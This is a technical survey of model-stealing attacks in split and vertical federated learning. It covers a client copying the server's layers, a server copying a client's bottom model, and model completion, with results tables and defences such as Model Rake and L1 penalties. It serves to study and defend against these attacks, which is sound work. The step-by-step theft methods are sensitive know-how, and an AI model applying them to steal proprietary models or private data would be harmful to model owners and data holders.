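*GM-ME*, gradient matching, uses the gradients directly. The attacker takes auxiliary images, queries each with different labels and trains ĝ so that it would have returned the same gradients as g. For an image x and a label y the loss is

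‖∇ₓ ℓ(ĝ(h(x)), y) − ∇ₓ ℓ(g(h(x)), y)‖².

The server supplies the gradient at the cut, and the attacker, who knows h, backpropagates it through h to x. To lower this loss, the attacker has to differentiate through that gradient, which is slow. In one test on a single graphics card, the whole attack took about 93 minutes, while the simplest of the five attacks took about five minutes.

The simplest attack is *Train-ME*. The attacker has some of the labeled training images and trains ĝ on them in the ordinary way, without sending any gradient queries.

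*SoftTrain-ME* also uses gradients. For each training image, the attacker requests the gradient under every possible label and uses these gradients to build a soft label, a set of weights over the classes in which the true class keeps most of the weight. If the true label is "dog" and the gradient for "cat" points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for "dog", then "cat" gets a larger share of the weight. The attacker trains the surrogate on both the soft labels and the true ones.

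### Results against a stable server

The main experiment uses VGG-11, an eleven-layer image network, on CIFAR-10. The target model correctly classifies 91.89% of the test images. Li and colleagues put the last 2, 5 or 8 layers on the server and the rest on the clients. In the stable case, the parties fine-tune a pretrained network, so the server's weights hardly change, and the attacker has 100,000 gradient queries. In the other case, they train from scratch and the server's weights keep changing. In the baseline, shown in the last column, the attacker trains a whole network on its own images without using h or the gradients.

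| Server's weights | Server layers | Craft | GAN | Gradient matching | Train | SoftTrain | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 2 | 91.64% | 91.86% | 92.02% | 92.05% | 91.99% | 49.64% |
| Stable | 5 | 83.46% | 84.93% | 80.28% | 90.82% | 90.48% | 49.64% |
| Stable | 8 | 35.48% | 18.82% | 12.45% | 70.28% | 71.32% | 49.64% |
| Changing | 2 | 85.99% | 85.99% | 53.06% | 90.58% | 90.31% | 72.63% |
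| Changing | 5 | 35.58% | 40.03% | 12.13% | 89.86% | 87.02% | 72.63% |
| Changing | 8 | 15.34% | 17.49% | 10.88% | 78.64% | 56.78% | 72.63% |

(Train, SoftTrain and the baseline use 1,000 training images in the stable rows and 5,000 in the changing rows, which is why the baseline is higher there.)

With two stable server layers, every attack gives a nearly perfect copy, and the one from gradient matching agrees with the target on 99.87% of the test images. With five layers, the attacks reach 80 to 91%, against 49.64% for training from scratch on the same 1,000 images. With eight, they reach 12 to 71%, and gradient matching is hardly better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. Li and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of unknown weights and the more complicated inputs to ĝ.

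Gradients alone can be enough to copy the server's part if the server holds few layers and keeps them fixed. How few depends on the network and the task. On CIFAR-100, where the target's accuracy is 68.64%, gradient matching reached 68.4% with three server layers and 1.28% with five. It reached 91.86% on CIFAR-10 with MobileNetV2, another image network, when the server held five blocks of layers and the target's accuracy was 93.82%.

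Gradient matching is also the most sensitive of the five methods to the choice of auxiliary data and architecture. It works well when the auxiliary pictures resemble the training data, as CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10, and badly with handwritten digits. With five server layers and 10,000 queries, it reached 65.77% accuracy when ĝ had the same architecture as g. When ĝ had one layer more or fewer, or was twice or half as wide, accuracy fell to between 11% and 18%. The same changes lowered Train-ME's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

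### When the server is still learning

The lower half of the table shows results with out-of-date gradients. With two server layers, the accuracy of gradient matching falls from 92.02% to 53.06%. The method tries to find one set of weights that reproduces gradients computed from many different sets, and no such weights exist. Li and colleagues got meaningful accuracy from it only by using just the gradients from the last few training steps, which leaves very little to learn from.

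Craft-ME has a similar problem, since the server's model may classify an image confidently at epoch 160 but not at epoch 200. GAN-ME's generator can adjust as the server's model changes, which may explain why GAN-ME does slightly better than Craft-ME with five layers. The attacker also has a less accurate model to copy, because training on noise images and false labels lowered the target's accuracy by two to three points.

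(The paper's text credits the attacks without training data with about 86% on five changing server layers. In its table that figure belongs to two layers, and the best result for five is 40.03%.)

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed this picture considerably with *EMGAN*, a follow-up by the same first author. They observed that the earlier attacks trained the surrogate only at the end, on whatever images the generator produced last. In EMGAN, the attacker trains the surrogate ĝ from the first epoch, alongside the real model. The attacker sends each batch of generated images to the server, uses the returned gradients to improve the generator, and trains the surrogate on the same images. Ten generators take turns to avoid near-identical images, and the attacker blends images together for more variety.

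With five server layers, training from scratch and no training data, this reached 81.3%, where GAN-ME got 45.5%. Most of the gain, over 28 points, came from starting early. The surrogate learned more slowly with changing gradients than with stable ones but ended up more accurate, so a server is not safe just because it is still learning. Li, Chen and colleagues think the surrogate did better because a changing server makes the generator produce more varied images, starting with easy ones. If so, inconsistent gradients are a problem for an attacker who wants to match them, but much less for one who only uses them to produce training data.

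### The attack that needs no gradients

Train-ME does not use gradients, yet it has the best accuracy in five of the six rows of the table. In the row for eight stable layers, SoftTrain-ME beats it by about one point.

What Train-ME relies on is h. The attacker's 1,000 images are only 2% of the training set, but h has learned from all of it, and the protocol hands h to every client. With five stable server layers, that inheritance is worth 41 points over the baseline. With eight, when the client holds only three layers, it is still worth about 21. (Model completion, in vertical federated learning, rests on the same idea.)

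The copy is about as accurate as the target and mostly fails on the same images. With five stable server layers, the target is wrong on 8.1% of the test images and the copy on 9.2%, yet the two disagree on only 5.2%. Both must therefore be wrong on at least 6%, so the copy fails on at least about three quarters of the images the target gets wrong. Some images are hard for any network, but shared lower layers probably account for much of the overlap.

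Gradients matter more when the attacker's own data are poor. On a small set of handwritten characters in 62 classes, with five server layers, Train-ME reached 67.70% and SoftTrain-ME 74.46%, almost matching the target's 74.62%. *EMGAN* shows the same pattern when data are scarce. With 50 training images, its attack reached 83.65% and Train-ME 71.71%. With 200 images, its lead was only about 2.5 points.

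The difference is largest when the attacker has seen only some of the classes. In one *EMGAN* experiment, each client had images from just two of the ten classes. An attacker with 50 such images reached 19.49% accuracy, about the maximum for a classifier that can recognize only two of the ten classes. An attacker with no images, whose generators could produce inputs for any class, reached 65.47%. This was slightly better than the target model, whose accuracy had fallen to 63.25% because of the uneven data and the attack.

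Work on a related problem also suggests that exposed layers help an attacker considerably. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) studied models on phones and similar devices, where the owner hides some layers in secure hardware and leaves the rest readable. The attacker could also query the model for labels a limited number of times. Against existing ways of dividing the model, the stolen copies were 3.76 to 3.92 times as accurate as copies of a fully hidden model. Leaving the entire model readable raised the factor only to 4.24. The paper recommends dividing the network before training, so that the readable part is a public model anyone could download and small hidden parts hold everything learned from private data.

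Some owners would also want to protect the client's half. In *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2025) consider a company whose proprietary lower layers sit on customers' devices, where a customer can copy them. In their method, the server adds a small signal to the gradients it returns, which trains a secret pattern into the embeddings. The pattern can help prove where a copy came from, but it doesn't prevent copying.

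### Protecting the model or protecting the data

Moving the cut layer down, so that the server holds more of the network, makes the server's part harder to copy, and eight server layers would stop most of the thefts in the table. But the clients then have fewer layers between their raw images and what they send, so the server can reconstruct the images more easily. Li and colleagues measured this with an inversion attack, in which the server trains a network to turn embeddings back into images. The average squared error of the reconstructions was 0.0217 with four server layers and roughly half that, 0.0114, with five.

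*EMGAN* resolves the trade-off with a rule that clients get the fewest layers that keep the reconstruction error above 0.025. For VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, this meant six client layers and five server layers, and *EMGAN*'s model-stealing attack works well at that split. However, the rule is only as reliable as the inversion attack used to measure the error. Li and colleagues had measured an error of 0.0114 for the same split, less than half the threshold.

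The trade-off between the two risks can also change. Li, Chen and colleagues point to earlier work in which special pretraining made embeddings harder to invert, so that clients could manage with fewer layers. Since their own attack weakens when the client holds less of the network, this pretraining should help protect the server's model too.

Li and colleagues propose a different defence, an L1 penalty. The training loss gets an extra term, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights in h, which pushes many of those weights towards zero. The lower layers then extract less useful features, and a thief inherits less. For five server layers and Train-ME with 1,000 images, the results were:

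| Penalty λ | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.71% | 90.23% | 0.0114 |
| 0.00005 | 90.43% | 87.45% | 0.0270 |
| 0.0001 | 88.37% | 82.18% | 0.0239 |
| 0.0002 | 85.00% | 76.45% | 0.0145 |

The mildest penalty is the most attractive. It lowers the real model's accuracy by 1.3 points and the copy's by 2.8, and it more than doubles the reconstruction error, which helps protect the clients' data. But the copy is still good, with 87% accuracy. The strongest penalty lowers the copy's accuracy by nearly 14 points, but it also lowers the real model's by almost 7 and removes much of the protection for the clients' data. The trade-off is even worse with four server layers, where the real model loses 8.5 points and the copy loses 10.5.

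Li, Chen and colleagues also judge the drop in accuracy too high, and suggest withholding gradients selectively. An attacker's generated images have an unusually low loss because the attacker has optimised them for it, so the server can return gradients only to clients whose loss is above some multiple of the average. This cut their data-free attack from 81% to 38%, but cut the attack with 50 real images only from about 84% to 75%. The defence also depends on honest clients having plenty of data. If they have little, as on phones, their losses are too similar to the attacker's for the server to tell them apart.

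### Language models in pieces

Reviews of split learning have mostly covered attacks other than a client copying the server's model. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) sorts attacks into model inversion, inference, backdoors and poisoning, with no class for this kind of theft. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (2025) lists "functionality stealing", but there the server imitates the client's layers to reconstruct data. The strongest evidence on theft by clients still comes from two papers with the same first author, on small image classifiers. *EMGAN* stated that split federated learning had not yet been deployed in practice at the time.

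Split learning has since attracted interest as a way to fine-tune large language models. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common layouts. In the two-part layout, the client runs the first layers and sends the labels to the server, much as in the experiments on images. The label for each word or word fragment is the one that follows it, so a client that has the text also has the labels. In the U-shaped layout, the server runs only the middle layers.

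Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, say that one reason to divide a model this way is that its owner may want to keep the weights secret, but the attacker they study is a curious server that wants the clients' text. Two features of their U-shaped design would help a client trying to copy the server's middle block. The block is frozen, so the gradients a client has collected stay valid. The client also receives the block's output, a long vector for every token, so it can train a surrogate on complete input-output pairs and hardly needs gradients. But the server holds most of the network, and the attacks on VGG-11 quickly became less effective as the server's share grew. Without an experiment on such a block, it is hard to know whether the client's advantages outweigh the difficulty of copying so much of the network.

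The closest measurement for language models comes from *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026), which studies a different kind of theft. Volunteers train a model together, each running a few consecutive layers. A cheat could leave and rejoin under new names until it had held every piece, then put the pieces together. To prevent this, neighbouring participants regularly insert a random invertible matrix T at the boundary between them. One multiplies its outgoing weights by T, and the other multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse of T. The whole model still computes the same function, but pieces collected at different times no longer fit together.

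Long and colleagues tested the method on models with about half a billion and one billion parameters. An attacker who fine-tuned mismatched pieces until they worked together needed at least 60% of the text required to train a model from scratch. The method is therefore a strong defence against collecting weights, but it would be less effective against a client that trains a surrogate in a two-part layout. The transformations don't change the function from input to prediction, so they also don't change the gradients with respect to the input, which the surrogate is trained to match in gradient matching.

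## Can the server copy a client's bottom model from its embeddings?

The institute, as the server, receives the embeddings of the hospital's scans but not the scans. Attacks on bottom models differ mainly in what the server uses in place of the scans.

### How much an embedding reveals

Suppose the hospital's bottom model is linear and turns 100 measurements from a scan into 64 numbers, so it has 6,400 weights and 64 constants. If the institute knew the measurements as well as the embeddings, each patient would give it 64 equations, and 101 suitable patients would be enough to find all 6,464 unknowns. If it had only the final logit for each patient instead of the embedding, with a linear top model and the insurer's embedding held fixed, the same 101 patients would reveal only 101 numbers, which describe the hospital's and the institute's models combined.

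The server can't normally solve for the weights of a neural network like this, but it can fit a surrogate ĥ by regression:

choose ĥ to minimise the sum of ‖ĥ(x) − z‖² over all known pairs of an input x and its embedding z = h(x).

Each case supplies 64 targets. A surrogate that comes close to them also fits straight into the top model, which the server already owns.

### Guessing the inputs

The attacker in *UnSplit*, by Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022), has no data at all and knows only the architecture of the bottom model. This can happen when a researcher designs the whole network and healthcare providers run the lower layers. The server never sends the client anything unusual. It takes an embedding z that the client has sent, starts with a random image x̃ and random weights for ĥ, and alternates between two steps:

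1. Hold ĥ fixed and change x̃ to lower ‖ĥ(x̃) − z‖² + λ·TV(x̃).
2. Hold x̃ fixed and change the weights of ĥ to lower ‖ĥ(x̃) − z‖².

TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It steers the search towards smooth images.

The trouble is that many wrong pairs of image and network produce the right embedding. If h is linear, z = A·x, then for any invertible matrix M the weights A·M⁻¹ and the input M·x give the same z. Smoothness and the known architecture rule out many such pairs, particularly in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over the image. But each layer the client adds gives the search more freedom. The copy's accuracy, with the surrogate in place of the original, falls accordingly:

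| Layers held by the client | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.45% | 86.11% | 58.03% |
| 3 | 93.75% | 81.24% | 55.15% |
| 4 | 76.27% | 66.17% | 43.69% |
| 6 | 63.3% | 16.12% | 18.54% |
| Original model | 98% | 88% | 71% |

An attacker without data can copy the first few layers of a simple network. On photographs, the copy is 13 points short even when the client holds only one layer.

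### Using the top model as a teacher

A server usually knows what the joint model is for and can often find a few labelled examples of the same kind. Gao and Zhang (2023), in *PCAT*, short for "pseudo-client attack", show how far these go. Their server is a company that provides computing power and would like to drop the client and keep all the revenue. It doesn't know the client's architecture. It attaches a new bottom model ĥ to its own top model g, freezes g, and trains ĥ on its labelled examples (x′, y′) to minimise

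ℓ(g(ĥ(x′)), y′).

In this formula, the server relies on g instead of the client's embeddings. Because g was trained on all of the client's data, it has learned which embeddings belong to which class. To lower the loss, ĥ has to produce embeddings that g classifies correctly, and these probably resemble the real ones.

In the stronger version of the attack, the server trains ĥ during the joint training, using the current g at each step. Only the client's cases update g, so the client sees ordinary training. With just ten handwritten digits, one per class, a network that the server trained alone reached 51.33% accuracy. Attaching ĥ to the finished top model gave 83.05%, and training ĥ alongside the joint model gave 90.7%. Li, Chen and colleagues saw a similar benefit from starting early when a client was copying the server's part. Gao and Zhang also found that it helped to skip the first batches,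 when g is still close to random, and to match the labels in each batch to the client's.

With somewhat more data, the results were:

| Dataset | Server's images per class | Server alone | Copy made after training | Copy made during training | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 | 63.38% | 91.67% | 96.89% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 74.16% | 85.62% | 89.48% | 93.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 10 | 13.62% | 69.8% | 73.46% | about 80% |

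Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs, and the server's ten images of each are far too few to train a network from scratch. Nearly all of the copy's ability must therefore come from the top model. The copy can also recognise classes for which the server has no examples. It correctly classified 94.95% of threes when the server had no images of that digit, and 70.2% of deer when the server had no images of deer.

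The bottom model is again harder to copy when the client holds more layers. On Tiny ImageNet, the copy's accuracy fell from 79.01% to 68.63% as the client went from holding one block of layers to four. Very little data isn't always enough for an accurate copy, since ten images per class on CIFAR-10 gave only 49.03%.

Gao and Zhang report 78.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with two blocks on the client's side, against 22.12% for UnSplit. The comparison isn't like for like, because their server had 500 labelled images while UnSplit uses none, and the network UnSplit attacked was only 71% accurate itself, against 93.2% for the one they attacked.

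A more important limit for vertical federated learning is that the client in these experiments holds the complete image. In the running example, g needs embeddings of both a scan and a record. The institute would have to obtain the scan, record and outcome for each outside patient, and train surrogates of both bottom models together. It could instead pair an outside patient's scan with the insurer's stored embedding for another patient with the same outcome, but then the scan and the record would come from different patients. Gao and Zhang tested neither approach.

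### Matching the embeddings themselves

A surrogate can work well with the top model without closely imitating the bottom model. *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) trained a surrogate much as in the simpler attack above. Its loss on the server's data was about the same as the real model's loss on the client's data. But a decoder that turned the surrogate's embeddings back into images failed on the client's embeddings, because the surrogate had overfitted to the server's data and learned to encode images differently.

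Their attack, SDAR, adds a discriminator d, a network that estimates the probability that an embedding came from the real client. The server trains d to give high values to the client's embeddings and low values to the surrogate's. The surrogate in turn minimises

ℓ(g(ĥ(x′)), y′) − λ·log d(ĥ(x′)),

so it has to classify correctly and also fool the discriminator. This is the "adversarial regularization" of the title. It makes use of the client's embeddings without requiring the scan behind any of them.

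Zhu and colleagues use the surrogate mainly to recover private images, so they measure reconstruction error rather than the accuracy of the copy. On CIFAR-10, when the client held 15 of the network's 20 layers, SDAR's error was 63% lower than PCAT's, which suggests that its surrogate had learned embeddings much closer to the real ones. SDAR's error rose only from 0.0212 to 0.0297 when the server's auxiliary data shrank from the size of the client's dataset to a twentieth of that size. These results don't show that each image gets the right embedding, because the discriminator isn't given the real embedding of that image. A surrogate could swap the embeddings of two patients with the same outcome without the discriminator detecting it.

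The experiments also confirm that larger embeddings leak more information. Doubling the number of filters in each layer made the attack more successful, and halving it made the attack less successful. Zhu and colleagues criticise Gao and Zhang for testing clients that held at most four convolutional layers of a very wide network. The high accuracies in the table above therefore come from conditions fairly favourable to the attack. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024) describes another attack of this kind, which builds a substitute client from the client's embeddings and public data without knowledge of the client's model.

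### Regression on real pairs

The most direct attack needs the most access. Xu, Wang and colleagues published it in 2024, and Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Rake*, describe it and test it. After training, the server gets the client to process auxiliary inputs x_aux that the server also has. It records the embeddings and fits the surrogate by the plain regression from the start of this section:

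minimise ‖ĥ(x_aux) − h(x_aux)‖.

It needs no labels, no guessed inputs and no discriminator.

Whether a server can send such queries is disputed. Erdoğan and colleagues write that the server can't do so without violating the protocol, because the client decides what goes into its model. This is normally true during training, but once the system is in use, it depends on who may submit cases. If the institute can refer its own patients and keep copies of their scans, it can collect pairs of scans and embeddings without breaking any rule.

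Zhang, Yan and colleagues split the columns of several data tables among four clients and gave the attacker a tenth of the rows. On Covertype, which has seven classes and about 600,000 rows, putting the stolen bottom model into the joint model lowered its accuracy from 80.41% to 78.99%, and the two versions made the same prediction on 93.08% of the test cases. On three tables with two classes, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point and the predictions matched on 97% to 99% of the test cases. An attacker would rarely have so many rows from exactly the right distribution, so these results are close to a best case for regression.

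### Why noise and pruning do so little

The obvious defence is to make the embeddings less exact. A client can add random noise to them, or prune them by removing the smallest entries. It can also use DPSGD, which here means adding noise to the gradients that update the bottom model during training. Zhang, Yan and colleagues tuned all three for each dataset and compared them with their own defence, Model Rake. On Covertype they found:

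| Defence | Joint model's accuracy | Accuracy with stolen bottom model | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.41% | 78.99% | 93.08% |
| Noise on embeddings | 75.66% | 72.82% | 86.19% |
| Pruning | 78.19% | 76.49% | 88.67% |
| DPSGD | 77.96% | 78.51% | 92.79% |
| Model Rake | 80.34% | 36.87% | 34.15% |
| Model Rake, known to the server | 80.34% | 33.32% | 30.53% |

Noise lowered the copy's accuracy by about six points, but it cost the real model almost five. A short calculation explains why noise is so weak against regression. Let ε be noise with mean zero that doesn't depend on the input. The surrogate's expected loss is then

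E‖ĥ(x) − (z + ε)‖² = ‖ĥ(x) − z‖² + E‖ε‖².

The last term doesn't depend on ĥ, so the best surrogate for noisy embeddings is the same as for clean ones. The attacker only needs more pairs to find it. Consistent with this, Zhang, Yan and colleagues found that noise protected less as the amount of data grew. A larger surrogate, with five layers instead of three, also raised agreement under noise from 86% to 95%.

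Pruning and DPSGD have a different weakness. They change the client's bottom model, but the attacker can copy the changed model. A pruned model still gives the same embedding for the same scan every time, so a surrogate can learn to reproduce it. Under DPSGD, the copy was slightly more accurate than the original.

Noise works no better against PCAT, which doesn't need the embeddings to make its copy. On Tiny ImageNet, Gao and Zhang found that adding noise to the embeddings raised the copy's accuracy from 74.52% to 79.45%, while the real model stayed at about 80%. They think noise slows down the joint training, which gives the surrogate time to keep up. The same noise made the client's images much harder to reconstruct, so a defence can protect the client's data without protecting its model.

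Distance correlation, a training penalty that makes embeddings statistically less dependent on the inputs, has the same limitation. It gave no protection against theft by UnSplit. On MNIST, the client's model reached 96.34% accuracy and the copy reached 96.35%. In Gao and Zhang's test on CIFAR-10, a strong penalty cut the copy's accuracy from 82.77% to 55.13%, but it also cut the joint model's accuracy from 93.2% to 62.61%.

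### Two bottom models for one client

In *Model Rake*, each client trains two bottom models and uses a private hash function, a fixed rule that looks random from outside, to choose which one handles a given case. A surrogate then has to fit both models at once.

Two extra terms in the training loss keep the models apart. The contrast term adds up the cosine similarities between embeddings from different models, so that lowering it turns them in different directions. The alignment term rewards similarity between embeddings from the same model. The client minimises

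L + 0.6·L_contrast + 0.4·L_alignment,

where L is the ordinary loss of the joint model.

The proof that this defeats regression treats the two bottom models as matrices A and B and the surrogate as a single matrix S. The attacker minimises

Σ‖S·x − A·x‖² over the cases that A handles, plus Σ‖S·x − B·x‖² over the cases that B handles.

Setting the derivative to zero gives

S·(Σ_A + Σ_B) = A·Σ_A + B·Σ_B,

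where Σ_A and Σ_B are the sums of x·xᵀ over each group of cases. If Σ_A = Σ_B and their sum is invertible, then S = (A + B)/2, the average of the two models.

The equality is a mild assumption, because randomly dividing many cases makes the groups nearly alike. Linearity is a strong assumption, since the bottom models in the experiments were three-layer networks. But minimizing squared error pulls any network's predictions toward the mean of conflicting targets, so a flexible surrogate should also end up near the average if it can't tell from the scan which model processed it. The most important assumption is that the attacker fits one surrogate to all the pairs together.

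An average can be useless even when both models are good. Suppose the hospital's embeddings have two entries:

| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient who will return to hospital | (3, 1) | (−3, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Patient who won't | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | (0, 0) |

A nonlinear top model can handle both codes, for instance by checking whether the two entries have the same sign. The average is the same for every patient, so the top model can't use it to tell patients apart.

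On Covertype, the defence lowered the joint model's accuracy by 0.07 points and the copy's accuracy to 36.87%. On the three two-class tables, the copy's accuracy fell to around 50%, about chance level. Having two models explains only part of this effect, since the copy still reached 59.95% on Covertype without the contrast and alignment terms. The defence made training about 8% longer.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues also tested a server that knows about the second model but not which cases it handles. This server trained two surrogates. Its accuracy did not improve on Covertype, but it rose from 48.66% to 57.02% on the bank-customer table.

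In the example above, the sign of the first entry shows which model produced an embedding, so the server could improve its attack by fitting one surrogate to only the pairs from model A. Model A works for any patient because the hash assigned cases at random, and the top model accepts its embeddings. The alignment and contrast terms make the pairs easier to sort because they push the embeddings into two separate groups. The server may therefore be able to tell which model the hash chose without knowing the secret hash function.

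### Copying the neighbourhoods

A year later Qinbo Zhang, the first author of *Model Rake*, published an attack on it with other colleagues. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Split Learning Bottom Models by Recovering Embedding Geometry*, start from the observation that defences change the coordinates of embeddings but leave much of their arrangement intact. Their attack, VENOM, has the same access as plain regression and works in these steps:

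1. Collect embeddings of auxiliary inputs and make two slightly altered versions of each. Train an encoder e that places the two versions close together and versions of different embeddings far apart.
2. For each encoded embedding, list its nearest and farthest neighbours, each list being a tenth of the auxiliary set.
3. Train the surrogate to match the recorded embedding and also to land near the listed near neighbours and away from the far ones.

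The surrogate's loss for one case is

‖ĥ(x) − z‖² + KL − ½·(mean similarity to near neighbours) + ½·(mean similarity to far neighbours).

Each similarity is the cosine between e(ĥ(x)) and an encoded neighbour. The KL term converts the entries of z and of ĥ(x) into proportions and penalises the difference between them, so the surrogate also learns which entries are relatively large.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues report that VENOM beat standard attacks on six datasets, both with no defence and against several. Machine Heart's *When Usability Becomes a Weakness* lists the datasets as Bank, SUSY, Diabetes, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and NUS-WIDE. The following figures are second-hand, from PaperNotes' summary of the paper. "Directional noise" means two related defences that choose the noise's direction based on how the embedding reacts to changes in the input.

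| Dataset and defence | Copy by regression | Copy by VENOM | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, directional noise | 81.61% | 90.85% | 95.25% |
| CIFAR-10, directional noise | 52.16% | 61.59% | 69.57% |
| MNIST, Model Rake | 17.44% | 68.52% | 82.41% |
| CIFAR-10, Model Rake | 12.84% | 52.58% | 61.78% |
| Bank, Model Rake | 45.76% | 79.35% | 85.82% |
| NUS-WIDE, Model Rake | 46.82% | 67.51% | 76.39% |

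Model Rake stops regression here, as its designers found, but VENOM recovers most of the lost accuracy and comes within 6 to 14 points of the joint model. The neighbours matter most: on CIFAR-10 under Model Rake, dropping the two neighbour terms lowered the copy's accuracy from 52.58% to 24.72%. Searching for neighbours among the raw embeddings, without the encoder, lowered it to 32.03%.

The last column also casts doubt on the claim that Model Rake barely lowers the joint model's accuracy. On MNIST, the joint model's accuracy was 95.25% with directional noise and 82.41% with Model Rake. Unless the networks differed in some other way, the second bottom model lowered accuracy by at least 12 points. Zhang, Yan and colleagues had measured the drop on tabular data, not images, and each of the two bottom models learns from only half of the client's cases.

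Zhang, Shi and colleagues also say that VENOM remains effective when the auxiliary data come from another distribution. But according to PaperNotes, replacing CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images weakened the attack moderately, while using handwritten digits made it collapse. An institute could probably use scans from another hospital, but unrelated photographs would be of little use.

### Why useful embeddings are hard to disguise

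The usual explanation for VENOM's success is that the server needs the arrangement of the embeddings to make predictions, so a defence can't remove it. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* (2022) describes how embeddings of the same class gather together as a network trains, while those of different classes move apart. It treats this separation as the source of the leak and as apparently essential to the network's performance.

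Part of this follows from simple mathematics. Suppose the top model's output changes by at most C for each unit of distance between embeddings. Then

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ C·‖z − z′‖.

If two patients should get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their embeddings must be at least 0.8/C apart. The client can't move them closer without making the predictions less accurate.

The inequality allows patients with similar predictions to have very different embeddings. The top model can learn that two distant groups of embeddings both mean "will return", and Model Rake uses this freedom. The need to handle new patients limits it. The top model can classify a new embedding only if it resembles embeddings from training, so similar patients within each group must still lie near each other. Giving every patient a random embedding would remove these neighbourhoods, but it would also leave the top model with nothing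 to learn from.

A client could still remove everything that the prediction doesn't need from what it sends. In the extreme, it would send one number, its contribution to the final logit, instead of the 64-dimensional signal. This would hide many details of the bottom model and probably of the scans. It wouldn't prevent a functional copy, because a surrogate that feeds the same top model needs only the information that the top model uses. With enough scans and the corresponding numbers, the server could learn the function that maps a scan to its number.

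If the server can read the client's embeddings, the client can still try to hide which inputs produced them. The hospital can refuse to process scans that someone else supplies, or limit how many it accepts. This would deprive plain regression and VENOM of the input-embedding pairs they need. It wouldn't stop PCAT, which needs only a small labelled dataset and the top model that the server has been training.

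## How well can one client predict alone with its own bottom model?

The hospital in the running example never saw the outcomes, but the institute's gradients have shaped the hospital's bottom model, h1, to help predict them. When the partnership ends, the hospital may therefore not need a copy of the top model. It can add a small classifier to h1 and fit that classifier with a few labelled cases.

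*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this attack and called it model completion. The paper treats it as a way to steal the server's labels, but the resulting model can also label any new scan on its own. It has no input for the insurance record, so it isn't a copy of the joint function f.

### From half a model to a whole one

In the passive form of the attack, the client follows the protocol to the end and only then does the following:

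1. It keeps its trained bottom model h1.
2. It adds a classifier c with random weights, which gives the complete model c(h1(x1)).
3. It collects a few dozen labelled cases. Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy them from its own employees, and a hospital could phone some former patients.
4. It trains c and h1 together on these cases and on its many unlabelled ones.

The last step uses MixMatch, as Jagielski and colleagues did, to learn from the unlabelled cases. The client doesn't need to know anything about the top model's weights. *VMask* (2025), a later paper on protecting labels, gives c the same number of outputs as the top model. The client knows this number if it knows the possible classes.

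Fu and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets with two parties. They cut each photograph down the middle and gave each party one half. They also split each text in two, divided the 8,192 hashed features of an advertising dataset equally, and dealt out each patient's breast-tissue images in turn. The results were:

| Data | Labelled cases | Joint model | Completed model, training cases | Completed model, new cases | Active attack, new cases |
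|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.80% | 80.24% | 62.99% | 63.42% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 75.11% | 62.67% | 43.19% | 47.00% |
| CINIC-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 40 | 73.69% | 72.06% | 54.40% | 59.95% |
| Yahoo Answers (text, 10 classes) | 100 | 71.67% | 63.35% | 63.70% | 64.19% |
| Criteo (clicks on adverts, 2 classes) | 100 | 71.32% | 68.28% | 67.85% | 68.30% |
| Breast tissue (2 classes) | 70 | 83.40% | 76.14% | 75.19% | 76.73% |

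(For CIFAR-100, an answer counts as right if the true class is among the top five guesses. The breast-tissue figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of true cases found.)

A client that wants to predict alone needs a model that works on new cases. On photographs, the completed model does 17 to 20 points worse on new cases than on training cases, probably because h1 has memorised some of the training labels through the gradients. Text, adverts and tissue show almost no gap.

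### How much comes from the joint training

A client with forty labels could also train a model without h1, so the accuracies above don't show by themselves what the joint training contributed. *Protecting Split Learning by Potential Energy Loss* defines the "bottom model advantage" for this purpose. It is the attacker's error when it trains from scratch on its data, minus its error when it uses the same data and the trained bottom model. Fu and colleagues made this comparison only on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on new images was:

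| Labelled images | With the trained bottom model | From scratch | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.35% | 11.38% | 41.0 points |
| 20 | 55.42% | 11.66% | 43.8 points |
| 40 | 62.99% | 16.83% | 46.2 points |
| 120 | 63.05% | 18.46% | 44.6 points |
| 320 | 63.92% | 32.18% | 31.7 points |

With one labelled image per class, the model trained from scratch is barely better than guessing, while the completed model is right more than half the time. The advantage is certainly large, but it is probably smaller than the table suggests. Fu and colleagues left out MixMatch's image flipping and cropping so that one method would suit all kinds of data. An attacker with image data has no reason to leave these steps out, and they would probably help a network with random weights more than a trained one.

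The advantage is unknown on the other datasets. This matters most for Criteo, where random guessing would be right half the time if the classes were evenly balanced, and even the joint model gets only 71.32%.

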